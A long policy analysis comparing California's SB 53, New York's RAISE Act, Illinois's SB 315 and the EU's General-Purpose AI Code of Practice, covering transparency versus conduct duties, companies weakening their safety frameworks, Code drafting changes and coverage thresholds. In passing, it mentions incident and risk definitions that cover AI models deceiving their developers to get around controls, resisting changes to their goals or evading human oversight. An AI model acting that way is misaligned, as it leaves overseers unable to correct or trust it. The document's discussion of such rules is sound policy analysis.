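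Some companies have already weakened their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific danger thresholds, including some cyberattack thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded in tests. Google DeepMind replaced a fairly precise threshold for AI speeding up AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 pace, with a vaguer one, substantial acceleration. Neither company clearly explained the changes. The companies may have changed only their public documents and not the work behind them, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

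One company's lower standards can also allow others to lower theirs. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when it decides on a release. The version of Anthropic's framework in the study allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created much the same risk. Under rules like these, a floor that kept the least careful developer from lowering its standards would also help keep the others from lowering theirs.

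SB 53 offers only part of this protection. It requires a large developer to follow its framework, but the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have made xAI and Google DeepMind explain their changes but would not have prevented them. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. It published a long explanation, but SB 53 may not have covered the promise, because Anthropic had issued a separate, less comprehensive compliance framework two months earlier.

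The other argument for starting low is that legislators can raise the floor once they know more. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, called the bill's transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press. On this view, incident reports and published risk assessments will show where stricter rules are needed. The state's Department of Technology must start giving yearly advice on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to act on it. Unless an accident changes the politics, any increase would have to overcome opposition from the same companies, and it would need the signature of Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027.

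Illinois has already gone further than California, with yearly audits that begin two years before California's would have.

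## Duties to disclose and duties to act safely

A transparency duty requires a company to disclose something but sets no level of safety for it to reach. If a law required Birch to publish how long it tests each model, Birch could comply by publishing "two days". A conduct duty requires a company to act safely in a specified way, such as by testing, securing or withholding a model. A law requiring two weeks of tests would impose a conduct duty, and Birch would have to test for longer. The three state laws consist mainly of transparency duties. Their most important conduct duty requires each large developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself.

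### What the clauses require

SB 53's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the protections it then applies, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from its internal use of its models. Each time it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. It can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why.

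None of these clauses sets a level of safety. The developer picks its own thresholds and protections. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the section does not require it to use any. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk stops Birch from claiming two months of tests, but Birch can still truthfully report two days.

New York and Illinois copied most of this wording. But in the New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, which may make it harder to comply with only general statements. The table sorts the main clauses that apply to large developers.

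| Subject | Kind of duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Transparency | Publish it | Publish it, in detail | Publish it, from 2028 | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Changes to the framework | Transparency | Publish and justify within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog saying how and why |
| New models | Transparency | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Report to the AI Office |
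| Serious incidents | Transparency | Report to the state | Same | Same | Report to the authorities |
| Outside checks | Conduct | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exemptions |
| Following the framework | Conduct, with content the company writes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| Bringing risk down to an acceptable level | Conduct, with a level the company sets | No | No | No | Yes |

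The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes furthest towards imposing duties to act safely. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Commitment 4, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the company to decide on this basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model.

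The company still writes its own criteria for what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify them, and the framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", a standard that depends on what the rest of the field can do. At least once a year, the company must also examine whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has followed it. The state laws also require a yearly review, but they don't specify what the company has to find out.

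According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the Code's required outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter binds only the companies that sign it.

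### Rules that a company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Publishing alone would be a transparency duty, but because the developer must also comply with the framework, the state can enforce its promises and fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking them. New York and Illinois use the same formula. These promises have more force than those made under the voluntary Seoul commitments, but the company still decides what to promise.

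Suppose Alder promises that outside experts will spend eight weeks trying to break the safeguards of every new model. It releases six models in a year and keeps the promise for five, but cuts the sixth model's testing to six weeks after a rival announces a competing product. Birch promises only "testing appropriate to the model". It also releases six models, and its own staff test each one for two days. Over the year, Alder's models get 46 weeks of outside testing, while Birch's get 12 days of testing by employees. Only Alder has broken the law, because it did not keep its promise for the sixth model.

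Alder's lawyers would probably advise it to replace "eight weeks" with "sufficient time". SB 53 allows this if Alder publishes its reasons. Alder could then shorten the testing of every model without breaking the law. So the clause gives a careful company a reason to promise less and does very little to change Birch's behavior.

Other clauses slightly offset this. Birch has to summarise its risk assessments for each new model, so readers may notice how little it tested. If it claimed its testing was rigorous, the state could call the claim misleading, although SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's Attorney General could argue that one line about appropriate testing doesn't describe anything "in detail". Specific promises also give outsiders something to check. An early complaint under SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, rested on safeguards OpenAI had described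 in its own framework.

Illinois adds the yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

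But the company decides what it intends. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework section of the act, which sets no minimum amount of testing. Birch could therefore get a clean report in the same year that Alder's report lists a material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A good auditor might use that assessment to show how little Birch does, if auditors turn out to be able to check this.

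Illinois lawmakers passed an audit requirement by wide margins, 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California's lawmakers had dropped a similar requirement eight months earlier.

### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

Two American bills contained a much stronger duty to act safely. One of them, California's SB 1047, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a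 year later, also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, so its lighter duties were probably the more important difference between the two bills.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, as part of the original RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences between that bill and SB 53. The amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed and replaced the entire original article. The New York State Senate text of the original bill includes the ban and a separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the replacement contains neither.

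| Provision | Original RAISE Act | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Written safety policy | Must describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects |
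| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Incidents to report | Include theft of model weights and critical failures of controls, if they show an increased risk | Mostly limited to incidents that have already caused harm |

The change to the written policy requirement matters for Birch. The original wording required a safety policy to describe protections good enough to reduce the risk, so a policy that promised only "appropriate" testing might not have counted as one. The amended act defines a framework simply as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

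Some amendments weakened the act, but others strengthened it. The old definition of critical harm started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The new definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 and includes models that evade human control. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments also removed some demanding language about causation. Under the original bill, harm that another person did with a model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and it was foreseeable as a "probable consequence". The amended act also creates an office that can make rules to implement it. The act expressly lets the office consider new reporting and publication requirements, but has no similar clause about new safety requirements.

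Whether the ban would have stopped Birch depends on how courts would have read "unreasonable". New York's Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release before any accident, but would have had to convince the court that two days of tests left an unreasonable risk, in a field where nobody can reliably quantify risk. The ban resembled the standard of due care in Varian's analysis, which works well if the court picks the right level and companies can predict it. Hochul's complaint that the original act lacked "adequate specificity" has some merit here. Until courts had decided a few cases, Alder might have delayed a safe model out of caution while Birch gambled that nobody would sue.

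A ban of this kind would still have had a big advantage over the framework clause, because Birch couldn't have escaped it by writing a vaguer document.

### How companies rewrite their promises

A large developer can change its framework whenever it likes, so the framework clause is only as strong as the framework's latest version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was newly added. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act or what would follow from a bad test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a commitment without changing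 its force did not.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is the same if the moves are left out, but it falls to about 48% if the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted as changes. The study therefore shows that companies usually weakened the commitments they altered, but not that the frameworks got weaker overall.

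Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn about the changes from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account. For 64% of the material changes in those pairs, the company didn't say which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30% if a general hint is enough, such as a mention that procedural commitments had changed. On the stricter test, companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

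OpenAI promised in an early version of its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained in the next version, and none of the twelve items in the company's changelog mentioned the change. Anthropic is the only company that has published marked-up copies showing every edit, but it didn't publish one for its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes.

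The other four pairs, which contained 88 material changes, all came from xAI, which published no account of any of them. Half of those changes came in a revision between December 2025 and June 2026, and 24 of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. SB 53 was in force by June, and it required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days if the revision counted as a "material modification", a term the act doesn't define. The act doesn't seem to have made other companies more forthcoming either. The share of unannounced changes was 60% in three revisions before 2026 and 67% in five revisions afterwards, but the sample is too small to tell us much.

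Claude, Anthropic's model, first classified all 710 entries, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Further runs of Claude repeated the work, which led Zhu to re-examine another batch of disputed entries. No other person classified the changes independently, and Anthropic's own frameworks were among those Claude assessed. Two other versions of Claude agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had properly announced a change, so the 75% figure is more trustworthy than the 64%. On one sample, the rate of unannounced changes was 58% by Zhu's classifications and 52% and 55% by theirs.

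Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether each one makes the framework stricter or weaker. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires this, because a company can justify a revision, or describe it in general terms, without listing each altered promise. A list would also help auditors in Illinois, who might otherwise check a company against its newest framework without realising that last year's was stricter. But the duty would still only require disclosure, so Alder could announce that it had replaced "eight weeks" with "sufficient time" and then test for less than eight weeks.

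### Whether to start with disclosure

The usual argument for starting with transparency duties is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write good conduct duties. For example, lawmakers might reasonably require companies to test whether a chatbot will answer questions about viruses. If companies then began selling AI agents that could order laboratory supplies, a company could pass the test and still sell something dangerous, and updating the law would take months or years.

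Legislators also have little evidence for setting specific safety requirements. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built for either job. If that is right, a legislature that set a minimum testing time of two weeks would be guessing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends reporting requirements as an early step because they help governments develop expertise without significantly hindering innovation.

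This is a good reason to collect information, but a weaker reason to require nothing more. The laws will produce their evidence slowly. New York's office has to start publishing yearly reports on serious incidents in January 2028, and the Illinois agency has to publish its first by January 2029. The reports will give "anonymized and aggregated" information, so the public won't learn from them which developer had the incidents. Most incidents also become reportable only once somebody has died or been injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's original bill would have captured more near misses, such as the theft of a dangerous model before anyone used it, so the amendments that removed the ban also weakened the case for starting with disclosure.

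A harder problem is that publishing a fact reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. If Birch reports two days of tests, a customer could switch to Alder, an employee could resign, or an investor could demand better testing. A company that cares about its reputation might test for longer to avoid this. But customers gain little from precautions against misuse by strangers, and employees who object may already have left. If Birch's owners don't care what outsiders think, they can keep publishing honest, alarming reports without changing anything. Under the state laws, everyone would then know which developer was the least careful, but that developer wouldn't have to take more care.

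xAI weakened several public commitments without explaining why, even though researchers and journalists were watching. This suggests indifference to public scrutiny but doesn't prove it, since xAI may have had good technical reasons that it didn't publish.

Disclosure can have some effect even on an indifferent company. A published risk assessment could help victims show that the company knew about a danger, and officials who read the confidential reports could warn other parts of government. If a disclosure caused enough alarm, legislators might require companies to act safely. How much this helps depends on whether they would act in time to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

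The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state an intent "to create more transparency" and mention the need for due care, but the act lets each developer decide how much care is due.

Duties to act safely needn't become outdated as fast as the argument for disclosure assumes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set the standards and revise them in cycles, using what private auditors learn from each round of inspections. The government, not the company, would assign the audits. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a bill in Congress would also have federal officials decide what counts as acceptable risk. Under either scheme, officials could raise Birch's two days to two weeks without a new law, though they would still need some way to tell whether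 two weeks was enough.

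## How the EU Code changed from draft to draft

The EU's Code contains more duties to act safely than the American state laws do, but no company has to sign it. Its drafters therefore had to consider which rules developers would accept as well as which would reduce risk. The three published drafts, with notes explaining many of the changes, show how those two aims conflicted.

### The price of a signature

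A voluntary code can get more signatures by requiring less. Suppose a draft code sets a minimum time for testing new models, and three developers are deciding whether to sign. Alder already tests for two months and would accept any minimum up to that. Cedar tests for two weeks and would accept up to four. Birch tests for two days and would accept up to one week.

If the code requires four weeks, Alder and Cedar sign, Cedar doubles its testing, and Birch stays out. If the code requires one week, all three sign, but only Birch has to change. The drafters then give up two weeks of extra testing at Cedar to get five more days at Birch. That could be worthwhile if Birch is by far the riskiest of the three. But if the drafters insist on getting every signature, Birch effectively decides how strict the code is, and it has reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

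The EU's drafters were in a stronger position than this, because the AI Act applies to a company like Birch whether or not it signs. The Commission also promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The more a company values those benefits, the stricter the Code can be before the company refuses to sign. The drafters also couldn't weaken the text indefinitely, because the AI Office and a board of national representatives had to assess whether it was adequate.

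### Four versions of the rules

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the safety rules. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

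| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Four | The same four |
| Risk thresholds | Tiers, one of them intolerable without safeguards | Tiers on a common scale where possible | Measurable tiers on each company's own scale | Each company's own tiers, with reasons |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | For every identified risk, unless a similar model is already safe | Required, with exemptions |
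| Report on a new model | To the AI Office before release | By release | By release | By release, though an interim report can come first |
| Serious incidents | Report them, and near misses | Near misses become optional | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Deadlines kept |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed duties above 50 employees | No retaliation, whatever the company's size | Part of a "healthy risk culture" |
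| Small firms | Simpler compliance where appropriate | Lighter governance targets | Lighter governance rules | Relief extended to somewhat larger firms |

The compulsory list of risks shrank with each draft. The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to speed up AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second merged the AI research risk into loss of control, which it renamed "loss of human oversight". The third restored the old name and made discrimination optional. The drafters wrote that some of the risks they left off the list were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

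For catastrophic risk, this narrowing probably did little harm. The drafters also described the remaining risks more fully. In the third draft, for example, loss of control included models that resist changes to their goals or evade human oversight. Some companies wanted different changes to the list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the AI company Hugging Face repeated an objection to the selected risks that it had raised since the first draft. It welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies concentrate on more immediate dangers instead of predicting technology years ahead.

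### A common scale for danger

The change most relevant to the least careful developer was to risk thresholds. The first draft required each company to sort dangers into tiers, including one that would be intolerable without safeguards. The second draft added that, where possible, companies should define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale". Officials could then have compared Birch's framework with Alder's to see whether Birch was willing to release a model at a level of danger that Alder considered unacceptable.

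The third draft dropped the common scale. The drafters said the scale "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define their tiers in different ways, such as by what a model can do or how much harm they expect. Their objection was reasonable, because it is hard to put the ability to find software flaws and an estimate of expected deaths on one scale. But without a common scale, a company can set its threshold too high, and officials have to detect this from the company's own justification.

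The third draft also tightened the thresholds. It required tiers to be measurable for the four main risks, and each company to compare its test results with its own criteria when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. For example, if Birch said it would not release a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus, it would need a way to measure that ability and would have to use the result in its decision.

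The final text also raised the general standard of care. The second and third drafts said that a framework didn't have to be "the most detailed, most thorough, or most conservative" to count as state of the art. The recitals of the final version, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leave this out. They state that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, so a company that wanted to use a cheaper test would have to justify it.

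### Outside testing

The first draft would have committed companies to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. It was less strict than it first appears, because it didn't define "sufficient" and applied the general commitment only "as appropriate".

The second draft required outside testing for a particular risk if the company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company that looked for an outside assessor in good faith and didn't find one could test the model itself and explain why.

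Suppose Birch's new model is better at biology than any other model on the market. The second draft would require Birch to have outside testers check it for biological risk. Birch could skip this if it decided that the model was no more dangerous than a rival's and could produce enough evidence, but the draft didn't specify how much was enough.

The third draft made testing the default for every risk that a company identified. A company could claim an exemption for a model that was similarly safe to another, but only if the other model was already on the market, had no known serious safety flaws and was familiar enough to the company. The new model also had to score no higher than the other on tests of relevant capabilities and have no additional capabilities. The drafters warned that defining similarity too broadly in a related exemption, for models derived from an earlier safe model, could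 "open a big loop-hole".

The testing requirement would also have started only in November 2025, because some people doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators. A company that couldn't find one would have to take the extra uncertainty into account when it judged whether the risk was acceptable, which the second draft had not required. The drafters had thus weakened the rules on outside testing in December and restored much of them in March. The final text kept the general rule and the main exemptions.

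### Reports, records and smaller firms

The first draft required companies to send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a new model. The report had to be the same one that the company used for its own decision. The second draft dropped both requirements and made the report due by the time of release. The final text allows a company to submit an interim report by that deadline and the full report up to 15 business days later. If a release is careless, officials may not read the evidence until people are already using the model.

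The third draft also narrowed companies' duty to publish their frameworks and model reports. The first two drafts expected companies to publish both, with sensitive details removed, but the third required this only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office would still get unredacted copies, so the change mostly affected researchers, journalists and the public.

Incident reporting became stricter. The first draft had no specific deadlines. The third gave companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity incident or the theft of model weights, and ten or fifteen for various harms to people, property or the environment. It also raised how long companies must keep records from 12 months to 36. It required companies to include any known near misses that came before a similar serious incident, but did not restore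 the first draft's general duty to report near misses. The rule on stolen weights goes beyond SB 53, which requires companies to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

The security rules also became more specific. The first draft let each company set the level of protection for model weights in its own framework. The second and third used a benchmark from the research organisation RAND and called for security that could withstand well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees. Under the later drafts, Birch couldn't comply just by writing down that its security was weak.

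The second draft would have required companies to reassess released models at least every six months and to check after six months whether they had followed their frameworks. The third draft replaced the fixed cycle with reassessment after important changes and dropped the separate compliance check. The final text restored the compliance check as part of the yearly framework assessment.

The third draft also removed the performance indicators, such as a target that 100% of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier. A legal news summary by LexisNexis (2025) describes this as part of a shift from prescriptive rules to results. Removing the indicators made compliance with the Code harder to check, but companies could have met some of them without doing much. The drafters removed one on evidence-gathering because companies could game it.

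Whistleblower protection changed in nearly every version. The second draft spelled out duties from an existing EU directive for companies with more than 50 employees, such as acknowledging a complaint within seven days. The third moved those details to a note, partly to avoid conflicts with the directive, and added a promise not to retaliate against workers who gave officials information about systemic risks. The promise covered small companies, which the directive did not. The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowers and treats the absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture. When the chairs presented the final text, they warned that legal protections were still limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

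Relief for small firms became more specific. The third draft let a company with fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets assign oversight to one board member, where a larger company would use a committee. The final text extended the principle to small mid-cap companies, the next size up, and mentioned exemptions from some reporting duties. This relief probably had little effect on the total risk, because the chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only about five to fifteen companies, few of which were likely to be small.

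### What lobbying can explain

The best evidence of company influence comes from the drafters' own explanations. In the second draft, they wrote that providers feared outside testing could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". In response, they limited when such testing was necessary and made clear that companies could disagree with the testers' recommendations. They moved the deadline for model reports because providers worried that an earlier one might imply that they needed permission. They also loosened the publication rules after providers said these were too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the third draft, they cut the compliance check after complaints about paperwork, "in particular" from providers.

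Company influence on other changes can only be inferred. The drafters said they dropped the common risk scale because of an inconsistency in their own text, but didn't say who had pointed it out. They also didn't name companies as the reason for removing discrimination from the compulsory list. Companies would have welcomed both changes, but a lawyer trying to make the rules consistent might have welcomed them too.

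Companies had special access to the drafters, who held separate workshops for model providers alongside working groups open to other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, argued in April 2025 that these workshops gave technology companies a privileged role. The workshops make it more likely that companies influenced the Code, but they don't show that any particular clause changed as a result. Other participants also got some of what they wanted. The drafters required companies to keep incident records for longer because participants asked for it, and clearer reporting deadlines had broad support.

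*EU AI Act* (2025), a news article on the third draft, reported that the draft "tiptoes towards gentler guidance for Big AI". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, responded that the Code should properly reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. She compared the Code to safety standards for car engines, because thousands of applications depend on the same few models.

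The US government also put pressure on the Commission through its mission to the EU, which sent a letter opposing the Code in spring 2025. News of the letter came in April, after the third draft, so the letter is unlikely to explain the changes made by then. It could have affected the final text, but any effect is hard to identify because that text was stricter than the third draft in some places and looser in others.

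The law limited the drafters, because a code for complying with the AI Act can't easily go beyond what the act requires. They said they narrowed the publication duty to align the code more closely with the act. The chairs of the safety chapter later wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but didn't say which changes each had led to. Companies that complained about duties outside the act may have been protecting themselves, but they may also have been right about the law.

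### Who signed and who refused

TechInformed reported that more than 25 companies had signed by early August 2025, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Amazon, Anthropic and IBM were also signatories by March 2026, according to the wiki article. The chairs expected the safety chapter to cover at most fifteen companies, so at least ten of the signatories probably had no model that it covered. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier developers accepted the safety rules.

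Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters. It called the Code too restrictive and said the Code took Europe "down the wrong path". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the act. These objections applied to the Code as a whole, so it's unclear whether a weaker safety chapter would have changed Meta's mind.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the wiki article still listed it as a partial signatory in March 2026. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it accused the copyright rules of overreach. That left it bound by the AI Act on copyright and transparency, but without the Code as a way to show compliance on those subjects.

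No Chinese developer was on the August 2025 list. Zhipu AI, which had joined the Seoul commitments, was absent, as were Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not. Some signatories had reservations. Google's Kent Walker warned that the act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, especially if their rules delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Microsoft's Nanna-Louise Linde said the act would benefit from simplification.

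### Whether the concessions were worth it

The AI Act already imposes the basic duties, so the concessions did not secure them. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Meta must do all of this even though it did not sign the Code. The Code adds agreement on what the duties mean in practice. If a signatory skips a required outside test, officials can point to the clause it accepted, but with Meta they may first have to argue about whether its own methods are good enough.

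That makes winning over one more reluctant company less valuable. A company that refused to sign a stricter Code would still have been bound by the act. Officials may also use the Code as a rough yardstick when they judge a company that hasn't signed, although the company can choose other methods. If they do, each concession lowers what they expect from non-signatories as well as signatories.

But a Code that most frontier developers rejected would have been much less useful. The AI Office would have had to examine a different approach to compliance at each company, and it was already short of staff (the chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people). Some concessions were therefore worth making to get most of the leading developers to accept one set of procedures, particularly concessions on paperwork that did little to reduce risk.

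xAI is the best example of what the Code gained. Stelling and colleagues had given its framework the lowest score of twelve for treating risks. By signing the safety chapter, it accepted outside testing, with the usual exemptions, and a duty to decide whether a model's risks were acceptable before releasing it. This is close to what a floor is supposed to achieve with a careless developer. But xAI's public objections concerned the other chapters, so there is no sign that it would have refused a stricter safety chapter.

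Dropping the common risk scale is harder to justify. The scale would have helped officials find the company with the loosest limits, and the drafters did not say that anyone had threatened to stay out of the Code because of it. They could have kept a common scale for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, and let companies define their own scales for the rest.

Later versions could restore some of what the drafters gave up. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. But according to the preamble to the third draft, companies would need to sign any updates, so a company could decline a stricter version, and the drafters would face the same bargaining problem at each review.

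## Which developers the thresholds leave out, and how a law can be avoided

A developer that refuses to sign the EU's Code must still obey the AI Act, but one that falls outside a law's thresholds has no obligations under that law, however careless it is. The thresholds therefore determine whether minimum standards apply to the least careful developer, and some developers can choose whether to fall within them.

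### Who falls inside

The three state laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations and, for the main duties, $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The EU has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, so its provider has the systemic-risk duties. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk.

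The five companies named in the table met both state thresholds in 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The other developers are invented.

| Developer | The three states | EU, if it sells there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | Main duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Start-up with a 3 × 10^26 model, $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
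| The same start-up, once a company with $10 billion in revenue controls it | Main duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Established company with a 5 × 10^25 model and $2 billion in revenue | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Small laboratory with a 10^24 model that can only design viruses | None | None, because the model isn't general-purpose |
| Firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model | None | Usually none as a model provider |

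The start-up shows the main weakness of the revenue threshold. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a company can spend billions on computing and still not count as large. The classification also lags behind growth. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until 2028.

New York's original act would have handled the start-up better. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

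The compute threshold will cover more developers as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### What binds a smaller frontier developer

Under SB 53, the start-up's report on a new model need only give details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the start-up must report a serious incident within 15 days. But the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to "a large frontier developer", so the Attorney General cannot seek a fine under the act if the start-up hides an incident. Other laws might allow one, since SB 53 leaves duties under them intact.

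The whistleblower rules are stronger. They bind every frontier developer, and an employee who suffers retaliation can go to court. Under the California Legislature's text, once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. But these rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, and a careless start-up may not employ anyone to do that. Employees without those duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

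New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers. New York's act has no whistleblower rules. Illinois's act has them but creates no private right to sue.

Few companies are likely to be in this position at first. SB 1047 paired the same compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, and companies that can afford that often have large revenues. But the group will grow if computing gets cheaper, and a new company trying to catch up may be more tempted than most to skimp on safety.

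### Training just below the line

The simplest way for a company to avoid the state laws is to stop training just below the threshold, for example at 9.5 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 makes this harder because it also counts later training. If the company then used another 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the act would cover the model. The act also applies to a company that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold, so the company's duties begin before the run ends.

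In the EU, this model would be far above the presumption's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rules can also cover a model below that threshold, because the Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California has no such power and would need a new law to do the same.

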